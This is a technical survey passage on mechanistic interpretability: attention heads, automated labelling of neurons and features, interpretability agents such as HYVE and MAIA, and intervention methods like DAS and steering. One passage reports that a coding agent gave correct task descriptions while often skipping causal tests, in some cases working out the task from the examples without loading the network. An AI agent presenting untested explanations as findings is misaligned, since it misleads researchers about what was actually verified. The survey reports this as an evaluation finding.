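Researchers have long disputed whether attention indicates importance. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects an explanation to do. Both papers dealt with attention as an explanation of a model's decision, but the same problem arises when researchers use a head's attention pattern to choose an intervention target.

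A head with sharply focused attention may still have little effect on the model's prediction, because its output may be tiny, later layers may not use it, or another head may supply the same information. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables and has three heads per layer for comparing columns. They measured how widely each head's attention was spread, from 0 for a single position to 1 for an even spread. On a task where the answer was $a \cdot b + c$, Heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both scored 0.22. Removing Head 2 changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, but removing Head 0 had almost no effect.

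This result is a clear but narrow counterexample to the idea that concentrated attention implies importance. It comes from two artificial datasets, and the measure shows how focused the heads were but not whether they focused on the same columns. Removing one head at a time could also miss a role that Head 0 plays if another head can take it over.

The Python programs gave a similar result in language models. Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with their programs, starting with the programs that fitted best. In TinyLlama-1.1B, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads did no better than deleting them. Many of the patterns that were easiest to describe came from heads that mostly attended to the first token, and the model could do without those heads. Beyond about a quarter, replacing heads did better than deleting them, so the programs had captured something the model used.

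A head that attends almost entirely to the first token can still carry information, though researchers often treat such heads as idle. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes early heads whose output size carries information about position. The first token always supplies the same value, but the amount of attention it gets depends on the position of the token attending to it.

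### Heads with several jobs

A single label is also accurate only if the head does one thing. In 2024, researchers checked whether this was true of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using SAEs trained on the outputs of each attention layer. Each SAE feature is a direction across all the heads in a layer, so the length of the part belonging to one head shows how much that head contributes to the feature. For every head, the researchers took the ten features it contributed to most and judged whether those features shared a theme. They did for only 14 heads, which suggests that over 90% of heads do at least two things. For example, head 10.2 appeared to copy numbers and to complete web addresses, and zeroing it made the model worse at both.

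This estimate depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 tracked the topic of the text, but the researchers counted it as having several jobs because some of the topics were unrelated. Another eight heads had only one or two features that did not fit with the rest. On the other hand, ten features may be too few to reveal a head's rarer jobs.

Newer work confirms that such heads exist but doesn't give a comparable percentage for a current model. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is the clearest case. Luger and colleagues now think that another head in the same model, which picks answers to multiple-choice questions, probably has one general job, finding the content that the model is about to repeat. It had also seemed to do many things, but its weights mapped the features for different situations close together. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based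 Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) finds a few heads in translation models that improve several unrelated tasks when researchers increase the heads' attention to the relevant words.

It is also unclear whether larger models have more of these heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that heads take on more functions as models grow. Elhelo and Geva found the reverse with MAPS. Among heads that implemented at least one of their 20 relations, 38% covered more than one category of relation in GPT-2 XL, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Their relations fell into only four categories, so they could have missed many other functions.

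Intervening on an attention head chosen for one task can disrupt others. Removing a head with three functions disturbs all three, and the score for one task doesn't measure the effect on the other two. A pipeline can check for these side effects by running the same ablation on unrelated text.

### Patterns nobody has named

An attention-shape score can detect only the patterns its designer thought of. A head that follows an unknown rule gets the same low score as a head that follows no rule, so a program that keeps only high-scoring heads will drop both. The rhyming head stood out on the HeadVis plot because it sometimes does ordinary induction as well, which raises its induction score. A head that matched only rhymes would have had an induction score near zero.

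Clustering avoids this problem because it needs no list of rules. Katzy and colleagues found patterns made of squares along the diagonal, which they believe nobody had documented before. The squares disappeared when the input was random tokens, which suggests that they reflect something in the code. The researchers do not yet know what the heads that produce them do. The clustering also put large and small squares into separate groups, because it compares whole images and does not match the same shape at different sizes.

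Some rules do not appear in any table of tokens. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head that picks out items that do not belong attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". It was responding to features for Zambia, which an earlier head had read from the name of a Zambian charity and written at the position of "a". When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

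## Explaining what a component does and testing the explanation

A positional score measures how much a component matters, and an attention pattern shows which positions a head attends to. To design an intervention, researchers also need an explanation, a testable statement of what the component does. A language model can write one from a few examples in a single pass, using little enough compute to cover millions of components. Since 2024, researchers have also built agents that run experiments on a component before choosing an explanation.

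### Labels written in one pass

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) applied the labelling method described earlier to neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 both wrote the labels and predicted activations from them. Each label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations on ten texts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

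In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to SAE features. Llama 3.1 70B labeled each feature from 40 short texts, for about $200 per million features. Its labels scored about as well as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person.

Predicting an activation for every token is slow, so the team introduced simpler yes-or-no tests. In detection, a model uses the label to predict which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the program highlights some tokens, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. A label that names the right token but the wrong context can pass fuzzing and fail detection. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the older method and 0.59 for detection. Running detection on 100 texts per feature still costs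 about $5,900 per million features, roughly 30 times as much as writing the labels.

### How a label can fit the examples and still be wrong

An automated pipeline labelled one SAE feature "third-person singular verbs", but new texts written to match that label did not activate the feature. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label fit the examples but was much too broad.

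A correlation score can also be high when a label is too narrow. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 3, and the label covers only the third token, so the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.94, even though the label misses one of the two tokens that activate the neuron.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the opposite error. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong only on texts that contain "2001". If one text in a thousand does, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random test texts will, so the label almost always gets a perfect score. If the test texts were chosen to match the label, about half would contain "2001" and reveal the mistake.

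Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they generated sentences that fitted it and searched a large body of text for sentences that activated its neuron. Only 64% of the cases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and 50% of the cases that activated a neuron fitted its label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels with higher original scores did not do better on this test, although those scores had little room to vary because all were at least 0.8.

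The choice of examples matters for writing labels as well as testing them. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were precise but did not cover many weaker ones, while labels based on the full range of activations were sometimes too vague. Some features have no simple description. *DECODE* describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where a different feature is active instead.

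Recent tests are designed to catch these errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) used two language models, each of which labelled features and tested the other's labels. The models received examples from across the activation range, and the tests included texts where a similar feature was active but the labelled one was not. In the "2000" example, a similar feature for "2001" could supply the texts that a random sample lacks.

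### From what activates a component to what it does

A label can correctly describe what activates a component and still give little help with an intervention. OpenAI points out that a neuron active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Changing its activation would have different effects in the two cases.

Huang and colleagues tested the effects by swapping activations between prompts. If certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". The researchers chose neurons whose GPT-4 labels matched the concept in each task. On most tasks, swapping these neurons had no more effect than swapping random ones. Swapping neurons chosen by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect,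 so useful neurons did exist, but choosing by label had missed them. No single neuron was enough to change the answer on any task.

Paulo and colleagues instead label a feature by its effect on the text the model writes. They generate text with and without an intervention on the feature, and a second model measures how much more probable the label $z$ becomes:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention}) - \log p(z \mid \text{text without})\right]$$

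If the log-probability of the label rises from −20 to −14, that pair of texts contributes 6 to the average. Comparisons between features have to use interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one word, which is easy to describe but uninformative. The method found a feature that made Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation, although the texts that activated the feature had no simple pattern. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a poor input label is not a good reason to discard a feature.

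Describing a feature by its outputs can also help find inputs that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports on a feature that seemed never to activate. Researchers described it from the words its output promotes, which concerned video games, and used that description to find text that activated it.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

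*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which appears to be the first agent to design its own experiments on a network's components. A 2023 agent explored black-box systems using only text inputs. MAIA uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to study neurons in vision networks. It usually starts with the 15 images that activate a neuron most, then generates or edits images to test its guesses. For example, if a neuron is active on a dog wearing a bow tie, MAIA can put the bow tie on a child or replace it with a plain shirt.

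Shaham and colleagues also built artificial neurons whose triggers they knew. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to an older one-pass method's 73% of the time, and to human experts' 53% of the time. In another test, MAIA helped repair a classifier that had learned to identify dog breeds partly by the background of the image. From 50 neurons, it chose 22 that seemed to respond to the dog itself. A classifier using only those 22 was right on 83.7% of images with changed backgrounds, compared with 77.9% for one using all 50 and 73.1% for the original network.

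MAIA still needed supervision because it sometimes looked for evidence that confirmed its first guess or drew conclusions from too few images. Most of its experiments also changed the input rather than the neuron, so they tested what activates a neuron, not what it causes. Code was another problem. When researchers ran MAIA with GPT-4o for *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), about 30 neurons got no description the first time, and they had to repeat the experiment for those neurons. Other models they considered could not write working code for MAIA.

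MAIA gives each neuron one description, although many neurons have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write broad descriptions of a neuron and split them into single conditions, which a program then grouped by meaning. GPT-4o revised each group's description up to five times, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, the revisions raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10. The system found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the other models. These counts are probably too high, because the groups can overlap. For example, one neuron's three meanings were the town name "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns of any kind. NeuronScope checks only whether a description predicts activations and does not intervene on the neuron.

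Explaining a component with an agent takes much more compute than labeling it in one pass. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for an SAE with thousands of features but practical once a search has narrowed them to a handful. It therefore makes sense for a pipeline to score components first and explain only those that score highly.

### HYVE: observe, hypothesise, validate

Conmy and colleagues had left the explanation of circuits to future work when they automated the search for them. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, took up that step in June 2026. Their agent, HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives a circuit and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It studies one component at a time:

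1. Observe. The language model plans what to measure, writes Python code to record activations or attention patterns, and summarises the results. It may not intervene yet.
2. Hypothesise. It proposes what the component computes, which tokens it works on and what it passes to later components.
3. Validate. It plans an intervention, such as an ablation or a patch, and states what should happen if the hypothesis is right. It then runs the experiment and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If the result is ambiguous, the instructions are to reject it.

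After a rejection, HYVE returns to step 2 with the failed hypothesis as extra information. It can try up to three hypotheses per component and make up to five attempts to run code in each observation or validation stage. If no hypothesis survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. After studying every component, it receives a list of five role tags for the first time. It assigns one tag and a short description to each component, and describes the task as a whole.

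### Building networks with known answers

Checking these explanations requires networks whose components have known roles. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, builds transformers of this kind directly from programs written in a language called RASP (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023). It turns operations on a single position into MLP layers, and operations that collect information from several positions into attention heads.

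One of these programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c x a", it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The program first gives each token a 1 if it is "x" and a 0 otherwise, then averages these numbers over all positions up to the current one. Tracr turns the first step into an MLP layer and the second into an attention head that attends equally to every position so far. It reserves a separate dimension of the residual stream for each step's result.

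Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy, with most of their weights equal to zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore train new transformers to carry out the same programs in the same way. The training has three aims:

- The new network must give the right answers.
- Swapping a component's activation between two inputs must have the same effect as swapping the matching step in the compiled network. If "c x a" receives the first step's output from "x x a", for example, both networks should answer 1, 1 and 2/3.
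- Swapping the activation of any component outside the circuit must leave the answer unchanged.

The third rule stops the network from doing part of the task somewhere else. It still lets an outside component add a constant, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Setting that component to zero would remove the constant and could break the network. This may be one reason why setting components to zero gave misleading results in the faithfulness tests that Geng and colleagues ran on InterpBench.

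Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks for their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench. They left out the networks for the IOI task because a model might have memorized the published circuit. They traced each of the 163 components back to its step in the program and gave it a tag and a description.

| Tag | Role | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Turns the input at each position into a new value | 72 |
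| Combiner | Merges two or more signals into one | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | 15 |
| Router | Copies information from one position to another | 11 |

All the aggregators and routers are attention heads, and the rest are MLP layers. Tagging every MLP layer "mapper" and every head "aggregator" would therefore be right 64% of the time without any experiment.

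### One component, from observation to explanation

Khan and colleagues describe how HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, studied the MLP layer that detects "x" in the running-fraction network. In the observation stage, the agent compared the layer's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, while the outputs for "a", "b" and "c" were within 0.07 of each other.

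The agent hypothesised that the layer detects whether each token is "x" and writes the same signal at every position. To test this, it replaced the layer's output at an "x" with its output at a "c", and vice versa. If the layer is only a detector, the network should treat the "x" as some other token and the "c" as an "x". The patches produced 97% and 99% of the expected changes. HYVE accepted the hypothesis, chose the tag "indicator" and wrote a description that closely matched the correct one.

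HYVE did less well on the attention head that averages the detector's signals. In one description, it correctly stated that the head computes the running fraction, but added that the head attends mostly to the "x" tokens. This cannot be right if the head takes a simple average. For "c x a", equal attention gives (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1/3, but a head with 80% of its attention on "x" would output 0.8. HYVE had planned to replace the head's output with an average and see whether the answers got worse. They would get worse whether or not the head's attention was equal, so this test could only show that the head mattered.

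### Results and where the failures arose

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the descriptions against the correct ones, giving 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct and 0 for wrong. The lower of the two scores counted. People rated the hypotheses and test plans from 0 to 2 on a smaller sample of 17 components.

| Model | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Hypothesis follows from observations | Quality of test plan | Code runs without error |
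|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Guessing by component type would score 64%, which makes the tag scores look less impressive. Qwen scored only three points higher than that. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models scored below 0.6.

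For each of the three proprietary models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from the observations. Most problems arose in later steps. GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Claude wrote reliable code but weaker plans. The plan ratings are less certain than the other human ratings because the two raters often disagreed on them.

Many of the coding errors were ordinary, such as using arrays of the wrong shape, misusing library functions, or omitting the special token that starts each input. If attempts were independent, a 52% success rate would produce a working program within the five attempts allowed per stage about 97% of the time. But models often repeat a mistake or replace it with a new one, and GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than the other two proprietary models. Stronger models released since then, including Claude Opus 5.5,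 which Kundu used in November 2026, may make fewer such errors, but better coding alone would not fix a test that cannot distinguish between two explanations.

A full run cost $148 with Claude, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $34 with Gemini, or about $0.20 to $0.90 per component. The cost per component is at least a thousand times that of a one-pass label from Paulo and colleagues' pipeline.

### What the experiments add

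Khan and colleagues checked whether each stage helped by removing either the observations or the tests. The table shows how often HYVE then described the whole task correctly.

| Model | Full loop | No observations | No tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

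Both stages clearly helped Claude and Gemini. The differences for GPT-5.4 may be due to chance, since they are about as large as its variation between repeated runs on a subset of the tasks. Removing the tests also lowered the quality of GPT-5.4's component descriptions by only 0.01, perhaps because so many of its experiments failed to run.

Task accuracy is a weak measure of whether an agent understands the circuit, because the agent also sees examples of inputs and outputs. HYVE's instructions are to trust the examples if they conflict with what it has found inside the network. The researchers always kept either the observations or the tests, so the results do not show how well a model would do with only the examples.

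A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, shows this weakness. Claude Code used the same model as HYVE, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and received the same information on 31 tasks, but it could choose its own method. It described the tasks correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HYVE, but ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 cases it relied on observations alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

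A correct answer is therefore no evidence that an agent tested its explanation. HYVE includes a test in its procedure, but the test can still crash or check something irrelevant to the explanation. A pipeline could check the experiment log for an intervention that ran successfully and treat any explanation without one as a guess.

### A circuit in a larger model

Khan and colleagues also tested HYVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, as in "A+B+C=". A team that included one of HYVE's developers had found the circuit in 2025. It was less tidy than the benchmark circuits because some heads back each other up and some components seem to produce the answer but are not needed. Khan and colleagues used their own ablations and patches to establish what each of the circuit's ten components does, and three people rated HYVE's descriptions.

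| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark but did worst here. It often treated a component as necessary because the component's output promoted the right answer. For example, the right answer was among the last MLP layer's five most promoted tokens 57% of the time, but removing that layer lowered the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

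The loop worked well when Claude studied head 16.1, which attends mostly to the third number. Claude first guessed that this head was the main route for that number. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy, so Claude rejected the guess and suggested that the head was a backup. It then removed the head together with the two stronger heads that carry the same number, and accuracy fell much further than when it removed only those two. In the researchers' own measurements, removing the two stronger heads left accuracy at 41%, and removing head 16.1 as well reduced it to 12%. Labeling the head in one pass, based on its attention, would probably have left the first guess uncorrected.

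Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models reliably, but Gemini's reversal is large enough to show that benchmark scores may not carry over to ordinary language models.

### What HYVE takes for granted

HYVE does not search for the circuit, so its results exclude errors that a search would introduce. Its standard instructions to the language model state that earlier work found every listed component to matter for the task. This is true in the benchmark, but it would have been misleading for the four unnecessary components of the Llama circuit. In a full pipeline, the instructions should allow the agent to conclude that a component does nothing useful.

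The benchmark networks are also small. Their circuits have an average of two components and carry out short, exact programs in which every component has one role. A component of a real language model can have several roles, as do the heads described earlier in GPT-2 small and Claude Haiku 3.5. HYVE studies a component only on the task HYVE is given, so even a correct and well-tested description may leave out what the component does on other tasks.

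## Designing the intervention

A researcher who knows what a component does must still decide what to change it to, how much of it to change, and how strongly. These choices depend on the purpose. To test a hypothesis about a mechanism, the researcher wants a change that the network could have made itself, in as few places as possible. The test is informative even if the output stays the same. To change behaviour, the researcher wants an effect that holds on new prompts and leaves the rest of the text intact, and may not care whether the network ever uses the same mechanism on its own.

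Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, designed interventions for both steering and interpretation. They trained them to switch the model between the right and wrong answer, leave unrelated tokens alone, and alter few activations. One version learned a vector $v$ to add to each activation, giving $h + \beta v$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. The other learned only a multiplier $\alpha$ for each activation, giving $h(1 + \beta\alpha)$. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one activation per layer and position, the first version learns 1,459,200 numbers and the second learns 912. On indirect object identification (IOI) and a task about capital cities, the multipliers worked about as well as the vectors and needed far fewer changes. The vectors also pointed in different directions across training runs, so a vector that changes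 the answer is weak evidence that the network uses that vector.

### Changing one variable at a time

The IOI task shows why a counterfactual prompt should change only one variable. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is "John", which is the second of the two names introduced. The S-inhibition heads could carry either the name to avoid or its position. Suppose these heads alone decide the answer, and we replace their outputs with those from a prompt that repeats "Mary" instead. Both the name and the position change, so the answer becomes "John" whichever one the heads carry.

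| Prompt that supplies the replacement | What differs | Answer if the heads carry the name | Answer if they carry the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Place | Mary | John |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Name | John | Mary |
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Name and place | John | John |

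Changing only the place or only the name distinguishes the two hypotheses. If both change, both hypotheses predict "John", so the experiment would appear to succeed without showing what the heads carry.

A second variable that changes along with the intended one is sometimes harmless, but this has to be checked. In CausalGym, a benchmark of mostly grammatical tasks, some sentence pairs contrast "senators" with "minister", which changes the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed. They also changed the noun alone, which on average had no effect on the output. A program can run this check whenever the second variable is known. Even the rebuilt pairs cannot separate plural number from the written form of plural nouns.

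Templates make this kind of control easy because a program can fill each slot separately. Language models can write pairs where no template fits. *Predictive Memory Localization* (Jing, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a generation step with a fixed output format to turn 3,000 questions from nine public sources into test material. For a chemistry question, this step produced two statements that differed only in the answer, 72.0 seconds or 56.6 seconds. It also produced prompts about closely related facts, which the intervention should not affect.

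Agents can revise their prompts as results come in. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents described below, Kimi K3 looked for a feature that represents Portuguese, without being given a list of what the feature might be confused with. It wrote a Portuguese passage about a trip to the market and compared it with English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician translations, which kept the topic but changed the language. It then tried an English text that quoted a Portuguese phrase.

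### Swapping part of an activation

Replacing a whole activation transfers everything that differs between two prompts at that point. An interchange intervention can be narrower and replace only the part that lies along chosen directions:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ comes from the prompt the network is running on, and $h_{\text{source}}$ comes from the counterfactual prompt. The rows of $R$ are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others.

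For example, suppose the base activation is (2, 1) and the source activation is (5, 4). Swapping only the first direction, (1, 0), gives (5, 1), with the first number taken from the source and the second unchanged. If the first number encodes the repeated name and the second encodes its position, the swap changes only the name.

A direction need not line up with a single number in the activation. Along (0.6, 0.8), the difference is 3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.2. The swap therefore adds 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.52, 3.36), and the activation becomes (4.52, 4.36). The second number is now higher than in either prompt, which matters for judging the methods below.

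### Learning the direction

A concept may lie along any direction in an activation, and there are far too many to try one by one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns the directions from examples:

1. A researcher names a variable, such as the country a city is in, and works out what the model should answer if that variable took its value from the source prompt.
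2. The program swaps along some initial directions and compares the model's output with that answer.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to make the answer more probable. The network itself does not change.
4. The program measures how often the swap gives the expected answer, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. As in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), this test should use new examples.

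DAS leaves several choices open. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that there is no systematic way to choose which hypothetical algorithm to test, and therefore which variables. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), the standard method also requires a manual search for the number of directions, although newer versions learn it. The layer and token position must also be chosen separately. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) uses activation patching to find the most important position, then runs DAS there and keeps the layer with the highest accuracy.

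Even with a carefully controlled dataset, the search may not find anything general. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used DAS to look for the carried digit in addition. In each pair of problems, the carry into one column differed, while the preceding output digit and the carry out of the column stayed the same. The learned regions covered about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions in both models tested. Even so, swapping them did not work reliably on 64 new pairs.

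### HyperDAS: learning the token positions too

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice of token positions with a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures an operation on another network. The hypernetwork receives a description such as "the country of a city", a base prompt such as "Vienna is in", and a counterfactual prompt such as "I love Paris".

1. It encodes the description while attending to the target model's activations on both prompts.
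2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a counterfactual token, along with the option of leaving each base token alone. Here it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It computes a vector $v$ from the encoded description and uses it to reflect a fixed set of directions, multiplying them by $I - 2vv^\top/(v^\top v)$. A reflection keeps the directions at right angles, so each concept gets its own valid set.
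4. It swaps the activations of the paired tokens along those directions, and the model answers "France".

During training, the pairings are soft weights, so gradients can adjust them. At test time, each token can have at most one partner.

The HyperDAS experiments used Llama-3-8B and RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without disturbing the others. If the base prompt asks what Albert Einstein studied and the source prompt mentions Marie Curie, swapping in Curie's field of study should change the answer from "physics" to "chemistry", while swapping in her year of birth should leave it unchanged. The overall score averages the success rates on the two kinds of test.

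HyperDAS scored 84.7 with a separate system for each of five kinds of entity and 80.7 with one system for all of them. The best earlier method, a version of DAS that always used the entity's last token, scored 76.0. But for Nobel laureates and occupations, HyperDAS changed the intended attribute no more often than the earlier method (55.4% against 56.0%, and 50.4% against 50.7%), so its gains there came from disturbing other attributes less. Training HyperDAS on one attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as training the earlier method.

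Sun and colleagues warn that a system this flexible could insert information into the model instead of finding what is there. If the hypernetwork had access to the attribute the prompt asked about, it could score well without locating anything, by intervening only when that attribute matched the description. They therefore hid this part of the prompt from it. They also had to penalise pairing one counterfactual token with many base tokens. When the penalty was absent or too strong, the system scored about 94% with soft weights but failed once each token could have only one partner.

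The choice of positions raises a further doubt, because a concept with one location should be read from and written to the same place. The higher-scoring version usually read from the last token of a city's name but wrote to the second-to-last. A version that treated both prompts alike scored 76.9, and only 54.8 when one system covered all entities. In late layers, HyperDAS chose punctuation in JSON prompts, which was not previously known to store attributes. These positions may be where the model stores the attributes, or just places where a trained intervention happens to work. HyperDAS also searches only one layer at a time and assumes that concepts correspond to linear directions.

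### When a learned direction creates an effect

Researchers have often taken a larger effect as a sign that a learned direction isolates a concept better. On CausalGym, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. But the whole activation includes the component along the learned direction, so it is odd that swapping only that component has a larger effect.

The two-number example shows how this happens. Suppose the output depends only on the second number. Replacing (2, 1) with (5, 4) raises the second number by 3, while swapping along (0.6, 0.8) raises it by 3.36, as calculated above. The rest of the difference lies along (0.8, −0.6), and swapping that part alone lowers the second number by 0.36, so the two effects add up to 3.

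Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this holds generally when the output responds roughly linearly: the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part exceeds the whole exactly when the remaining parts push the output back. With one pair of prompts, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

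where $\theta$ is the angle between the difference in activations and the direction to which the output responds, provided that this angle is below 90°. It is 45° in the example, so the best direction would give 1.21 times the whole effect, or 3.62. At 80°, close to the median that they measured just before the output, the limit is about 3.4 times.

In the extreme case, replacing the whole activation has no effect. Let the base be (2, 1) and the source (5, 1), with an output that again depends only on the second number, which is the same in both. Swapping along the diagonal still gives (3.5, 2.5), which raises the second number by 1.5. This happens because the diagonal combines the two numbers, so a difference in the first, which doesn't affect the output, changes the second, which does. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2024, and other researchers dispute their interpretation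 of it.

To measure how common such excesses are, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with different objectives on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first intervened on the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as switching prompts. The usual objective always rewards a higher probability for the counterfactual answer. With this objective, DAS exceeded the effect of switching prompts in 1,096 of the 1,124 task-model combinations where some single direction could, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of switching prompts. When the objective instead penalised any departure from the effect of switching prompts, the median result was within 3% of it. The excess persisted on new examples because the same artificial push works on them too.

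Deeper inside six smaller models, distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For a word in a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole activation produced 9% of the effect of switching reviews, while swapping only the component along the learned direction produced 86%. Much of the excess arose because later heads attended more to the altered position. Holding attention patterns fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total effect of whole-activation swaps.

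DAS also exceeded the whole effect on the rebuilt number pairs. This counts against the objection that the whole activation might contain a second feature that cancels the concept, in which case DAS would be right to separate them. If two features do cancel, the network passes on only their net effect. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although whole swaps had no significant positive effect, whether alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching prompts.

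If a learned swap has a larger effect than the whole swap, that need not matter to someone who only wants to change behaviour. But testing a mechanism requires comparing the two. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) adds other safeguards. It restricts DAS to linear directions, because Sutter and colleagues warned that an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. It also reports only how much the effect exceeds that of random directions, and checks predictions that the training did not reward, such as whether the directions still work on a different type of content.

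### Steering and rescaling heads

Steering needs no source prompt at generation time, because the direction $d$ that it adds is fixed:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

Steering adds a direction $d$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$. With $h$ = (2, 1), $d$ = (0, 1) and $\alpha$ = 3, the activation becomes (2, 4). The direction can be an SAE feature, or the average activation on texts with some property minus the average on texts without it. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the property. Unlike a swap, steering adds the same amount whatever the activation already contains, so $\alpha$ needs tuning.

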